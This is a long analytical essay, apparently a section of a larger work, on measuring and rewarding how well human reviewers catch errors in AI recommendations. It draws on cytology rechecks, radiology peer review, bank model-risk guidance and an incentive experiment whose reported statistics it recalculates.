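Some researchers already follow most of these steps in AI audits. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI including attempts to correct its errors, sorted events into groups and sampled from each with a known probability, so that its results could be scaled up to the full set. Annotators saw the 150 sampled events in random order, without knowing which system was involved or how each event had been scored earlier.

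The second step is the hardest, because auditors miss errors too. Laboratories that check Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer have long had this problem. *Informatics applied to cytology* explains that in the United States a technician can report a smear as negative without a pathologist seeing it, and that the standard safeguard is to recheck 10% of the negatives along with those from high-risk patients. According to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most laboratories that rely on rechecking report finding well over 95% of abnormal smears, while the figure in large blinded studies is around 80%. The recheck itself detects only about 30% of the abnormal smears that the first technician missed. The rechecker knows that a colleague has already passed every slide, and probably expects to find nothing.

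Renshaw and colleagues describe a better method, which puts a quick look before the full examination. At a laboratory in Montreal, a technician spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 slides and noted whether it looked abnormal. A different technician then examined the slide fully without knowing the first result. The laboratory could measure how often the quick look worked by checking it against the abnormal slides found in the full examination. If the quick look had spotted half of them, the laboratory would double the number of errors that the quick look had exposed in the full examinations. This correction still undercounts the technicians' errors somewhat if the slides they miss are also harder to spot at a glance.

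The laboratory estimated that its technicians found 85% of abnormal smears in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual rates ranged from 64% to 100%, but a few of these may be based on fewer than ten abnormal smears, because some technicians had examined only a few hundred slides and about 3% of slides were abnormal.

An office audit can use this idea by adding cases with known errors to the auditor's pile. If auditors notice only 60% of those errors, they would find three or four of the six errors in B's sample. Her employer would then put her catch rate above 50% unless it corrected for the errors the auditors missed.

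Auditors also see errors that are not there. In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) simulated radiologists grading an injury as absent, moderate or severe, with a second radiologist rechecking the grade. When the first recorded no injury and the second recorded a moderate one, the second was right 60% of the time, the first 34%, and neither 6%. They propose having three people recheck a few hundred cases to estimate how often each kind of disagreement is a real error. After that, one person does each recheck, and each disagreement counts as a fraction of an error. For the same total work, this method did better than both single rechecks alone and majority votes. Most of the researchers worked for a company, Covera Health, and real radiologists may not err in the way the simulation assumes.

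### How many agreements to audit

Auditing 500 agreements from each reviewer would find about 10 missed errors for A and 6 for B. This separates them better than rechecking 500 decisions of every kind, where the expected counts were 10 and 8, but it is still a weak test. About one time in five, auditors would find no more errors in A's sample than in B's. The estimate of B's catch rate is just as imprecise. Finding 6 errors in 500 is consistent with about 44 to 256 missed errors in her 9,880 agreements, or a catch rate between 24% and 65%.

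To have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference between A and B, the employer would need to audit roughly 4,000 agreements from each, or about 40% of their work. Planting 100 wrong recommendations would be enough to show the difference, since B would catch about 40 and A none. It would also usually distinguish B from a reviewer who catches 20% of errors, while random audits would need more agreements than either reviewer has handled to do so. Random audits need so many cases because almost every audited agreement was right, and agreeing with a right recommendation doesn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed a wrong one.

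Random audits work better for a whole team. If 25 reviewers like B each have 100 agreements audited, the auditors will find about 30 missed errors in 2,500 cases, a rate of 1.2%. The team's true rate probably lies between about 0.8% and 1.7%, which is precise enough to decide whether the software and its reviewers are good enough together, or whether they have become worse since last year. Planted errors can't show how many real errors get through, only how reviewers handle errors the employer invented.

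Even the team audit fails when the software is very reliable. If the software errs on 0.1% of cases and B still catches 40% of its errors, an audit of 500 of her agreements will find no errors about three times in four, and her estimated catch rate will then be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported that the test detected 100% of disease. In that study, 122 of the 435 women had the definitive examination, and one missed case would have cut the estimate to 70%. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified one in ten was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. An employer who finds no errors in 500 agreements should therefore report that the rate of missed errors could be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 in 10,000 agreements.

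### Auditing the doubtful cases more often

Employers can find more errors with the same number of audits by choosing cases that are more likely to contain them. Suppose the software was unsure of 1,000 of the recommendations that B accepted, and that half of her 120 missed errors are among them. The employer can choose how to divide its 500 audits between those 1,000 cases and the other 8,880.

| Audits of doubtful cases / other cases | Missed errors found | Typical error in the estimated total of 120 |
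|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from all agreements | 6 | ±47 |
| 125 / 375 | 10 | ±42 |
| 400 / 100 | 25 | ±73 |

The audit in the last row shows B four times as many of her own mistakes as a plain random sample does, but it estimates her errors less precisely, because each error that auditors find among the 100 other cases adds 89 to the estimate. Sampling doubtful cases moderately more often improves both figures a little, provided the software's confidence is informative.

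*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that audits every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and spot-checks a random fraction of the rest. At a spot-check rate of 5%, each error found by spot-checking counts 20 times. When such errors turn up, the threshold rises and more decisions go to an auditor. The user chooses what share of the errors may escape auditing, and in tests on safety screening, interview coding and data labelling, the actual share was usually close to the chosen one.

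The method audits an AI's decisions with no reviewer in between, but an employer could apply it to the recommendations its reviewers accept. It assumes that auditors are always right. Its guarantee also weakens as errors become rare. With a 5% spot-check rate and 200 errors, the share that escapes detection can differ from the target by 10 percentage points or more, and with 20 errors the method guarantees nothing.

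If reviewers learn that audits concentrate on doubtful cases, they may read those carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny. Including a random sample means that any agreement could be audited. Random checks can also find errors the AI missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checking in the US food aid programme. When the AI flagged a smaller share of the errors than the main analysis assumed, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25 to it. But the simulated programme never rechecked a flagged case after a reviewer had handled it, so any error the reviewer failed to correct remained. An audit of handled cases would catch some of those errors.

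### Radiologists who score one another

Radiologists have audited one another's reports for many years. In RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology, a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also scores the report on the previous one. She gives it 1 if she agrees, 2 if it contains an understandable miss, and 3 if a radiologist should get the finding right most of the time. She can also note whether the mistake was likely to matter to the patient. This adds little work, since she would look at the old images anyway.

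RADPEER, a peer review program for radiologists, breaks two rules for a good audit because the scorer sees a colleague's report before judging the images and can only score reports on patients who come back for another scan. In *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists gave RADPEER scores to 29,044 assigned cases. They recorded a discrepancy in 0.69% of cases and a clinically significant one in 0.42%.

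In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), an outside panel of experienced academic radiologists rechecked 200 to 300 randomly chosen cases from each of 42 radiologists. The panel found significant errors in 3.5% of cases, about eight times the rate in the colleagues' scores, though the comparison is rough because the practices and grading scales were different. With 250 cases each, radiologists of identical skill would have measured error rates ranging from about 1% to 6% by chance alone, so even the panel could identify only the worst individuals with any confidence.

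Some critics attribute the low disagreement rates in RADPEER to a reluctance to criticise colleagues. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports that blinded studies find disagreement rates of up to 30%, but adds that such studies use more abnormal images than a clinic sees and ask about more findings. Since most disagreements concern something the first reader missed, a sample of mostly normal scans will produce few of them even if the scorers are honest. Both explanations are plausible, and both would apply to an employer whose software is nearly always right.

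Bender and colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging, found that the scores had "little worth" and questioned using them to compare physicians. Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization* reports a survey in which most radiologists had since moved to peer learning, where colleagues discuss errors as lessons. Cindy Lee and colleagues, who ran the survey, wrote that radiologists find scoring their peers awkward and anxiety-provoking. Feedback may still be useful without the scores, since 78% of the radiologists in the workstation programme valued what they received. Employers therefore have a reason to use agreement audits mainly for teaching and to have outsiders do any audit that affects pay.

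### Cancers that surface later

Later diagnoses sometimes provide the ground truth for earlier readings. When a woman develops cancer soon after a normal smear or mammogram, doctors can re-examine the earlier image to judge whether the reader should have seen it. Missed errors are concentrated in these cases. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, linked about three million Polish smears from 2010 to 2013 to the national cancer registry. They found 613 normal results in women diagnosed with cervical cancer within 42 months, about two for every 10,000 normal smears, so a random audit would have had to cover thousands of slides to find one.

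A patient can develop cancer later even if the reader made no mistake, because the sample may have contained no abnormal cells or the cancer may have grown quickly. Macios and colleagues therefore had three pathologists, each with about 30 years' experience, recheck 374 of these slides mixed with 866 ordinary ones. The pathologists knew the study's purpose but not which slides came from which group.

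| Majority verdict on slides originally reported as normal | Cancer followed (374 slides) | Ordinary slides (830) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Unsatisfactory for evaluation | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No majority | 8.6% | 6.4% |

The experts called 54.6% of the smears that preceded a cancer abnormal, but they also called almost a quarter of the ordinary normal slides abnormal, perhaps because they were looking for mistakes. Without the ordinary slides for comparison, the audit would have suggested that readers had misread all of the 54.6%. The difference of about 31 percentage points is better evidence of misreading, though it can't show which slides the first reader got wrong. The experts agreed with one another only slightly better than chance on the ordinary slides (0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat better on the smears that preceded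 a cancer (0.27).

Outcomes also come late. The Polish audit took place between 2018 and 2021, up to a decade after the smears, too late for most readers to learn anything about a particular slide. Äijö and colleagues point out that few kinds of scan have an outcome comparable to a later cancer to check them against. Outside medicine, outcomes often reveal only one kind of mistake, because nobody learns how a rejected borrower or job candidate would have done. Relying on outcomes therefore brings verification bias back.

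### Spot checks as a basis for pay

Employers can also attach rewards to the audit. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study how to reward careful evaluation in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, using the example of students who grade one another's essays. One family of schemes rewards a student when her grade matches what other students report, but students can match without reading, for instance by all grading on length or on the number of grammatical mistakes. Gao and colleagues prove that no general scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest, careful grading earns them the highest reward.

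Their alternative ignores the other students. With some probability a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on whether the two grades agree. Otherwise she gets a fixed reward. She will read the essay if

probability of a check × extra reward from reading when checked > cost of reading.

If reading raises her expected reward on a checked essay by 0.4 points, and she would give up 0.04 points to avoid the effort, the assistant has to check more than one essay in ten to make reading worthwhile for her. Gao and colleagues prove that this simple rule needs no more checks than a scheme that combines checks with peer comparisons, under conditions that the known peer-comparison schemes meet. The paper is theoretical, but they report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

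A reviewer can copy the software's recommendation without effort, just as a grader can base a grade on an essay's length. Two reviewers who copy it will always agree, so a bonus for agreeing with colleagues rewards rubber-stamping. Unlike a grade based on length, the recommendation is usually right, so a reviewer who copies it passes nearly every check. Gao and colleagues note that if a signal available without effort were perfect, no amount of checking would induce effort. Their model also assumes that rewards cost nothing, which is reasonable for grades but not for wages. Random checks also do not avoid the rising pay described in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

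An auditor could learn more from each agreement by asking the reviewer to explain it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* for AI companies, where software now writes most of the code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI assistance, as in a thesis defence. If they could not show that they understood the work, it would stop until they could.

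Such a test of B's agreements would be informative for every file, not just the 1.2% in which the software was wrong, because a reviewer who accepted a correct recommendation without reading the file would struggle to explain it. A few dozen conversations might therefore be enough to tell A from B. Each conversation would have to happen within a day or so of the decision, before an honest reviewer forgot the case, and without giving her time to read the file first. Bodkin and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and a reviewer can understand a case well and still accept the wrong answer.

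## Scores that credit correct overrides

An employer who has audited a reviewer's agreements and rechecked her overrides can estimate all four outcomes and turn them into a score. Reviewer B handled 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 were wrong, and overrode 120, 80 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Suppose two colleagues handle the same cases. C overrides only ten glaring errors, and D overrides everything.

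| Measure | Calculation for B | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80 / 200 | 40% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 80 / 120 | 67% | 100% | 2% |
| Wrongful override rate | 40 / 9,800 | 0.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Net errors removed | 80 − 40 | 40 | 10 | −9,600 |

D has the best catch rate and C has the best share of correct overrides, so an employer who rewarded either figure alone would encourage the wrong reviewer. B ranks first on net errors removed. To calculate this figure, the employer needs the right answers only to the 120 cases B overrode, while the catch rate also requires an estimate of the errors she missed. Like accuracy, though, net errors removed counts every error as equally serious.

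Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, a reviewer can improve on the software only if she overrides it less than twice as often as it errs. An employer can therefore use the software's error rate to check her number of overrides without knowing the right answer to any particular case. In 10,000 cases, she must make fewer than 400 overrides if the error rate is 2%, and fewer than 20 if it is 0.1%.

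They also propose a score for the quality of reliance. It is 0 if the reviewer's final accuracy is the worst possible at her acceptance rate and 1 if it is the best possible. B accepted 98.8% of recommendations, so her accuracy could have been anywhere from 96.8% to 99.2%. Her actual accuracy of 98.4% gives a score of 0.67, the same as her share of correct overrides. The score equals that share for any reviewer who overrides less often than the software errs. For a reviewer who overrides more often, it equals the catch rate, unless she rejects nearly everything. Someone who overrode 90% of B's cases at random would score 0.90, so the score is a poor way to compare reviewers who override at very different rates.

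### Measures that use a first judgment

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. Their two measures require a blind first judgment:

- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept a right first answer, out of all those in which she was right and the AI was wrong.
- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all those in which she was wrong and the AI was right.

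Suppose B is right on 90% of cases when she works alone, and her errors are independent of the software's. Her initial answer is right on 180 of the software's 200 errors, and she keeps it on 80 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 44%. Her initial answer is wrong on 980 cases that the software gets right, and she switches to the software's answer on 940 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 96%.

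Another reviewer could have the same 40% catch rate but start out right on only 100 of the software's errors. If she kept her answer on 80 of those, her relative self-reliance would be 80%. She needs to learn to recognise more errors, whereas B already recognises most of them but then switches to the software's answer. An employer who looked only at the catch rate would give both the same training.

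The two measures also show why accuracy rewards acceptance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who judges first and then receives advice, and its formula for her final accuracy can be written with the same measures:

accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a) × relative self-reliance + (1 − h)a × relative AI reliance,

where h is her accuracy alone and a is the AI's. For B this is 0.882 + 0.018 × 0.44 + 0.098 × 0.96, or 98.4%. One extra point of relative AI reliance adds more than five times as much to her accuracy as one extra point of relative self-reliance, because she is wrong on her own far more often than the software is.

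Changing what the screen shows can therefore raise one measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on case features. The people who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

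Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. B meets this standard with 98.4% accuracy, but so does C, who missed 190 errors and reached 98.1%. The standard is a reasonable minimum for keeping a reviewer, but too low for awarding a bonus.

Asking reviewers how much they trust the software cannot replace any of these counts. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments also collected ratings such as confidence or trust, but they note that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

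### Skill and willingness to override

Like an airport screener's hit rate, a reviewer's catch rate can rise just because she has become readier to object. Signal detection theory, the source of d′, separates this from skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the reviewing, counts rejecting an error as a hit and rejecting a correct answer as a false alarm. In those terms:

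d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful override rate)]

A lower criterion, c, means she objects more readily. B has a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of about 1.4. The car buyers caught almost the same share of errors as B, but their d′ was about 0.3 because they rejected far more correct answers. Only 32% of their overrides were correct, and they added about 11 errors per 100 decisions. Mishra and colleagues measured these overrides but did not reward them.

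Published values of c can be compared only after checking the sign, because papers define it differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a lower c means that a reviewer tends to reject. *Beyond AI advice* treats correct advice as the signal, so a lower c means that a person tends to accept.

According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in how much evidence people demand. *Beyond Accuracy* considers two ways a long record of an AI's working might mislead a reviewer. The record might look so thorough that errors become harder to see, which would lower d′, her ability to tell correct work from incorrect work. Or each extra step might give her something else to doubt, so that she rejects more correct work although her d′ is unchanged. An employer who redesigns the work and sees only a rise in overrides cannot tell whether reviewers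 have become better at spotting errors or more suspicious.

### The chance of an error at which overriding pays

Suppose an employer credits a reviewer v points for a correct override and charges her w points for a wrongful one. Accepting a recommendation earns nothing. If she has read the file and thinks the software is wrong with probability x, overriding earns her xv − (1 − x)w on average. That is more than zero when

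x > w / (v + w).

If v = w, she should override when the software is more likely wrong than right, which is also the rule that maximises accuracy. If v = 4w, she should override when the chance of an error exceeds 20%. Say a loan application includes a payslip that looks slightly altered, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the software was wrong to approve it. If the credit and the charge are both one point, she would lose 0.4 points on average by overriding. If the credit is four points and the charge is still one, she would gain 0.5.

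If w = 0, the threshold is zero and D's policy of overriding everything earns the most, as it does under a bonus for planted errors that carries no penalty. Even when w is above zero, the same thing happens if v is too large relative to w. Because the software errs on 2% of cases, a reviewer who overrides without opening the file gains on average if v is more than 49 times w. At an error rate of 0.1%, v would have to be more than 999 times w.

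The table shows how B's results would change if she followed the threshold and her d′ stayed at 2.4. It assumes the usual bell-curve model of signal detection.

| Credit for a correct override | Override when the chance of error exceeds | Errors caught (of 200) | Wrongful overrides | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the charge | 50% | 67 | 23 | 43 |
| 4 times the charge | 20% | 112 | 122 | −10 |
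| 10 times the charge | 9% | 140 | 308 | −167 |
| No charge | 0% | 200 | 9,800 | −9,600 |

With a credit four times the charge, B's final decisions would be slightly less accurate than the software's. The employer may still want this if a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrongful override, because her overrides would then prevent 4 × 112 − 122 = 326 units of harm, compared with 243 under equal credit. The employer should therefore set the ratio of v to w according to the harm each kind of mistake does.

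If an employer could instead raise B's d′ to 3.0, equal credit would lead her to catch about 116 errors and make 25 wrongful overrides, a net gain of 91, more than twice the earlier gain. The ratio of credit to charge mostly determines how readily she objects, and it raises her d′ only if it leads her to read more carefully or learn from her results.

The threshold also works only if she can judge x. An overconfident reviewer who thinks an error is 60% likely when it is 30% likely will override and lose points, and she may keep doing so unless she sees how her overrides turned out. When a case has more than two possible answers, she and the software may both be wrong. If replacing one wrong answer with another earns no points, overriding gives a higher expected score than accepting only when v times the chance that her answer is right exceeds w times the chance that the software's is.

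*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives a similar rule for an operator deciding whether to engage a target with an automated weapon system. The evidence a rational operator needs depends on how common targets are and how good or bad each outcome is. If B's credit and charge are equal, she should override only if what she sees in the file is at least 49 times as likely when the software is wrong as when it is right. If v = 4w, about 12 times is enough.

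In the model, scoring people by values that differ from the software's also has a drawback. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the human and both weigh outcomes the same way, the human accounts for less than 10% of what the combined system does. When their criteria differ more than tenfold, that share rises to between 40% and 50%, although the automation is still much better at telling targets from other objects. An employer who credits overrides at four to one, while the software aims only at accuracy, creates a similar conflict, and some of the resulting overrides would correct the software's priorities rather than its mistakes. If the software produces reliable probabilities, it would be cheaper to have it apply the 20% threshold itself and leave reviewers to look for what it cannot detect.

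### When nobody knows whether the override was right

Crediting correct overrides requires knowing which ones were correct. In lending, hiring and bail, organizations often see outcomes for only some decisions. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A bank can check a reviewer's override when she approves a loan that the software recommended refusing, but not when she refuses one that it recommended approving.

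Suppose a bank scores a loan officer only on the outcomes it sees. She then gains nothing by catching bad loans that the software approved, because the bank never learns whether a refused loan would have defaulted. If the bank also penalizes her for approved loans that default, she can avoid every penalty by refusing every applicant.

The visible outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 9, so the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 90%. The software refuses 100 applicants, 75 of whom would have repaid. If a reviewer approves them all, 75 of her overrides will look correct and 25 will look wrongful. If she gains one point for each correct override and loses one for each wrongful override, she will earn 50 points while the bank loses 150 units. Making the penalty nine times the credit would fix this, because she would then expect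 to gain points only by approving applicants with more than a 90% chance of repayment.

Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was right. A borrower with a 5% risk of default is worth lending to, but one in 20 such borrowers will default. The employer has to average over many overrides to reduce the effect of luck, and C, who makes ten a year, would never make enough.

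A bank can fill in the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. With the figures above, every 100 such loans would cost 150 units, so few banks would want to make many of them. In medicine or criminal justice, a random decision may also be unethical. Alternatively, experts can decide the case again, which gives an answer for both kinds of override but makes the score depend on the experts.

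Late outcomes also distort the score. Most borrowers who will default on a five-year loan keep paying for the first few months, so a reviewer who approves risky applicants will look good at her first annual review. If her employer waits for the full term before crediting her decisions, she may have left by then.

Contested judgments cause a different problem, because an expert's mistakes can reward pointless overrides. If the expert who rules on overrides is wrong in a share k of cases, in either direction, a reviewer who overrides a recommendation that is certainly right still has a chance k of receiving credit. If a credited override adds v to her score and a rejected one subtracts w, she gains on average when k is greater than w/(v + w). With v = 4w, an expert who is wrong more than 20% of the time will reward her for overriding everything.

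Experts disagree that much in some fields. In the audit of Polish smears, the experts called almost a quarter of the ordinary normal slides abnormal. If software had recommended "normal" for 100 such smears and a reviewer had changed them all, she would have earned about 96 points (24 × 4) and lost about 76, for a net gain of about 20. Some of those smears may really have been abnormal, but she would have gained the points without looking at any of them.

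The employer could credit an override only if two experts independently support it. If each expert is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both would support 4% of wrong overrides. They would also deny credit for 36% of correct overrides, which would discourage reviewers with good judgment. Deducting as much for a wrong override as a correct one earns is more robust, since the expert judging the overrides would have to be wrong more than half the time before a reviewer gained by overriding everything.

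### Overrides in breast screening and banking

Breast screening data show how often extra objections are correct in practice. In the blind double readings described earlier, about 13% of the women whom only the second reader recalled had cancer. These recalls were not strictly overrides, because the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, but they had the same effect on the outcome. By the threshold formula, they were worthwhile on average if missing a cancer is at least 6.5 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and most people would probably say that it is. But the least certain recalls must have been correct less often than 13%, so the average does not show whether second readers should recall fewer women. The researchers did not test whether crediting readers would change the number of recalls or cancers found.

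US bank regulators encouraged a similar kind of record for 15 years. In guidance best known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) described overrides as cases where users ignore, alter or reverse a model's output based on expert judgment. It told banks to document the reasons for overrides and track how well they performed. These records would give a bank the numbers for B's first table, at least for decisions whose outcomes it could see. The guidance contains no figures on how often overrides helped.

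The OCC also warned that people who use models are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose pay rises with lending will check recommended refusals carefully and accept recommended approvals. Her overrides may be mostly correct, and her score high, while bad loans are approved. The bank can detect this by calculating her catch rate separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals, using an audit to estimate what she missed.

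The 2011 guidance suggested that banks tie pay and performance evaluation to the quality of model validation and to how critical and unbiased the review was. This applied to the specialists who test a model, not to the staff who use it on individual cases and may override it.

The regulators withdrew that guidance on April 17, 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), refers to overlays and adjustments to a model's output but does not mention overrides by users. It is not binding, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and said that the regulators planned to request information about how banks use AI. US banks that track overrides today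 therefore do so largely by choice.

In its 2011 guidance, the OCC advised that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve a model's performance, is often a sign that the model needs revising. But a reviewer who earns credits for correct overrides has a reason to hope that nobody revises it. Suppose 30 of B's 80 correct overrides come from the same fault, such as software that misreads the income of people with two jobs. If she reports the fault and the developers fix it, she loses 30 credits in every 10,000 cases. If she says nothing, she keeps earning them, and the software keeps making the mistake in cases where other reviewers don't notice it. The employer could remove this conflict by giving her at least as many credits for reporting the fault as she would have earned by correcting it case by case over the next year or so.

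## Bonuses for independent judgment

A credit for correct overrides pays a reviewer only when she disagrees with the software. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a bonus that pays her for working out a case herself and getting it right, even if her answer matches the software's.

### The effort-cost rule

Their model, which builds on earlier work by Bansal and others, gives the reviewer two options for each case. She can accept the software's answer or solve the case herself. Her choice depends on five quantities:

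- P_AI, the chance that the software's answer is right
- P_H, the chance that her own answer would be right
- γ, her reward for a right final answer
- β, her penalty for a wrong one
- λ, the cost to her of the effort of solving, in the same units as the reward

Accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β to her on average, which equals P_AI(γ + β) − β. Solving is worth P_H(γ + β) − β − λ. She therefore accepts when

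P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose she earns 6p for each right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would need 1p to make up for the effort of solving. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 70% of the time and the software 55%, solving is worth 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2p and accepting the software's answer is worth 0.55 × 6 = 3.3p. She accepts, although she knows her own answer is more likely to be right.

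A bonus θ for solving a case and getting it right adds θP_H to the value of solving, so she now accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β).

When θ = λ/P_H, the last term disappears and she picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. In the example, the bonus is 1/0.7, or about 1.4p. She earns it 70% of the time, so on average it exactly covers the 1p cost of her effort. Harder cases need a larger bonus, because they take more effort and she is less likely to succeed.

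An employer may not want to remove the bias completely. If she would be right 70% of the time and the software 69%, this bonus leads her to work through 100 cases to gain one more right answer. If a right decision is worth V to the employer, her effort is worthwhile only when her accuracy exceeds the software's by more than λ/V. The bonus that leads her to follow this rule is θ = (λ/P_H) × (1 − (γ + β)/V), or about 1.1p when V = 24p. When her own stakes match the employer's, the right bonus is zero.

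Holstein and colleagues note that effort is hard to observe, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes one way to estimate it. People chose between solving mazes with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation too for 50. The second offer then rose or fell depending on their choice. After five choices, the credits they were willing to give up measured how much effort the explanation saved them. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered to run until October 7, 2026, participants state what they would pay for recommendations that are right two-thirds of the time. Their answers will reflect both the effort saved and any accuracy they expect to gain.

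### Thirty distorted photographs

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online in the United States and randomly assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 photographs, blurred by visual noise, into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared with the system's answer, its confidence in one of four bands, and any bonus on offer. Participants could follow the answer or choose to solve the image themselves, which replaced the system's answer with a grid of the 16 categories.

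| Scheme | Pay for a right answer | Extra pay for solving and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on the 15 images where the system's confidence was below 50% |

Each scheme could pay up to £1.80 on top of a fixed £1. The researchers chose ten images that people usually get right and the system got wrong, ten where the reverse was true, and ten where both did equally well. The system was right on 15 of the 30.

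| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers, all images** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| People usually better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| System usually better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| **Accepted the system's answer, all images** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| People usually better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| System usually better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
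| Equally good | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| **Chose to solve, then gave the system's answer** | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| **Images completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

On images where people usually did better than the system, the system was always wrong, so the share of right answers measures how often people caught and corrected its errors. The targeted bonus raised this share by more than seven percentage points. The flat bonus made people less likely to accept the system's wrong answers but no more likely to find the right ones. People could reject the system's answer and still be wrong because each image had 14 other wrong categories.

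The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a higher mental load. They got about 15.4 answers right per person (images completed multiplied by accuracy), compared with 16.3 in the baseline group, so an employer with a backlog might prefer the baseline.

### Checking the statistics

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus raised accuracy significantly (t = 5.04, p < .001), but the group averages differed by only 0.09 standard deviations (d = 0.09). With 60 people in each group, a difference that small should give a t of about 0.5 (d × √30) and a p-value of about 0.6. A t of 5.04 would need more than 6,000 people per group.

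The extra people probably appeared because the test treated the weights described in the appendix as numbers of people. To allow for participants who completed different numbers of images, the researchers weighted each one by n/(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of images completed and p is the participant's accuracy. Someone who completed 25 images and got 65% right has a weight of about 110, so 60 such people have a combined weight of about 6,600.

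| Comparison with baseline | d | Reported t | t implied by 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, flat bonus | −0.10 | −6.01 | −0.55 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.04 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy where people were better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.69 | 1.4 |
| Acceptance, flat bonus | −1.59 | −133.48 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.06 | −7.3 |

The fall in acceptance remains clearly significant after this correction, but none of the accuracy results do. Even the seven-point gain where people were better could be due to chance. An experiment would need about 2,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect as small as 0.09.

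The weights also distort the size of the fall in acceptance. Here p is the share of answers that a participant accepted, so someone who accepted 4% counts more than six times as much as someone who accepted half. This pulls the bonus groups' averages towards zero. Averaging the acceptance rates for the three kinds of image gives 48% for the baseline, 21% for the flat bonus and 33% for the targeted one. On those figures, the targeted bonus reduced acceptance by about a third, whereas the overall averages give a reduction of three-fifths.

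The same averaging gives an accuracy gain of about four points from the targeted bonus, instead of one. Given the spread of scores implied by the reported effect size, that gain would still not quite be statistically significant.

Accuracy rose significantly on images with a bonus, by 1.3 percentage points, but the 1.0-point gain on the other images was not significant. Holstein and colleagues argue from this difference that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort, but the two gains are too close together to support that argument.

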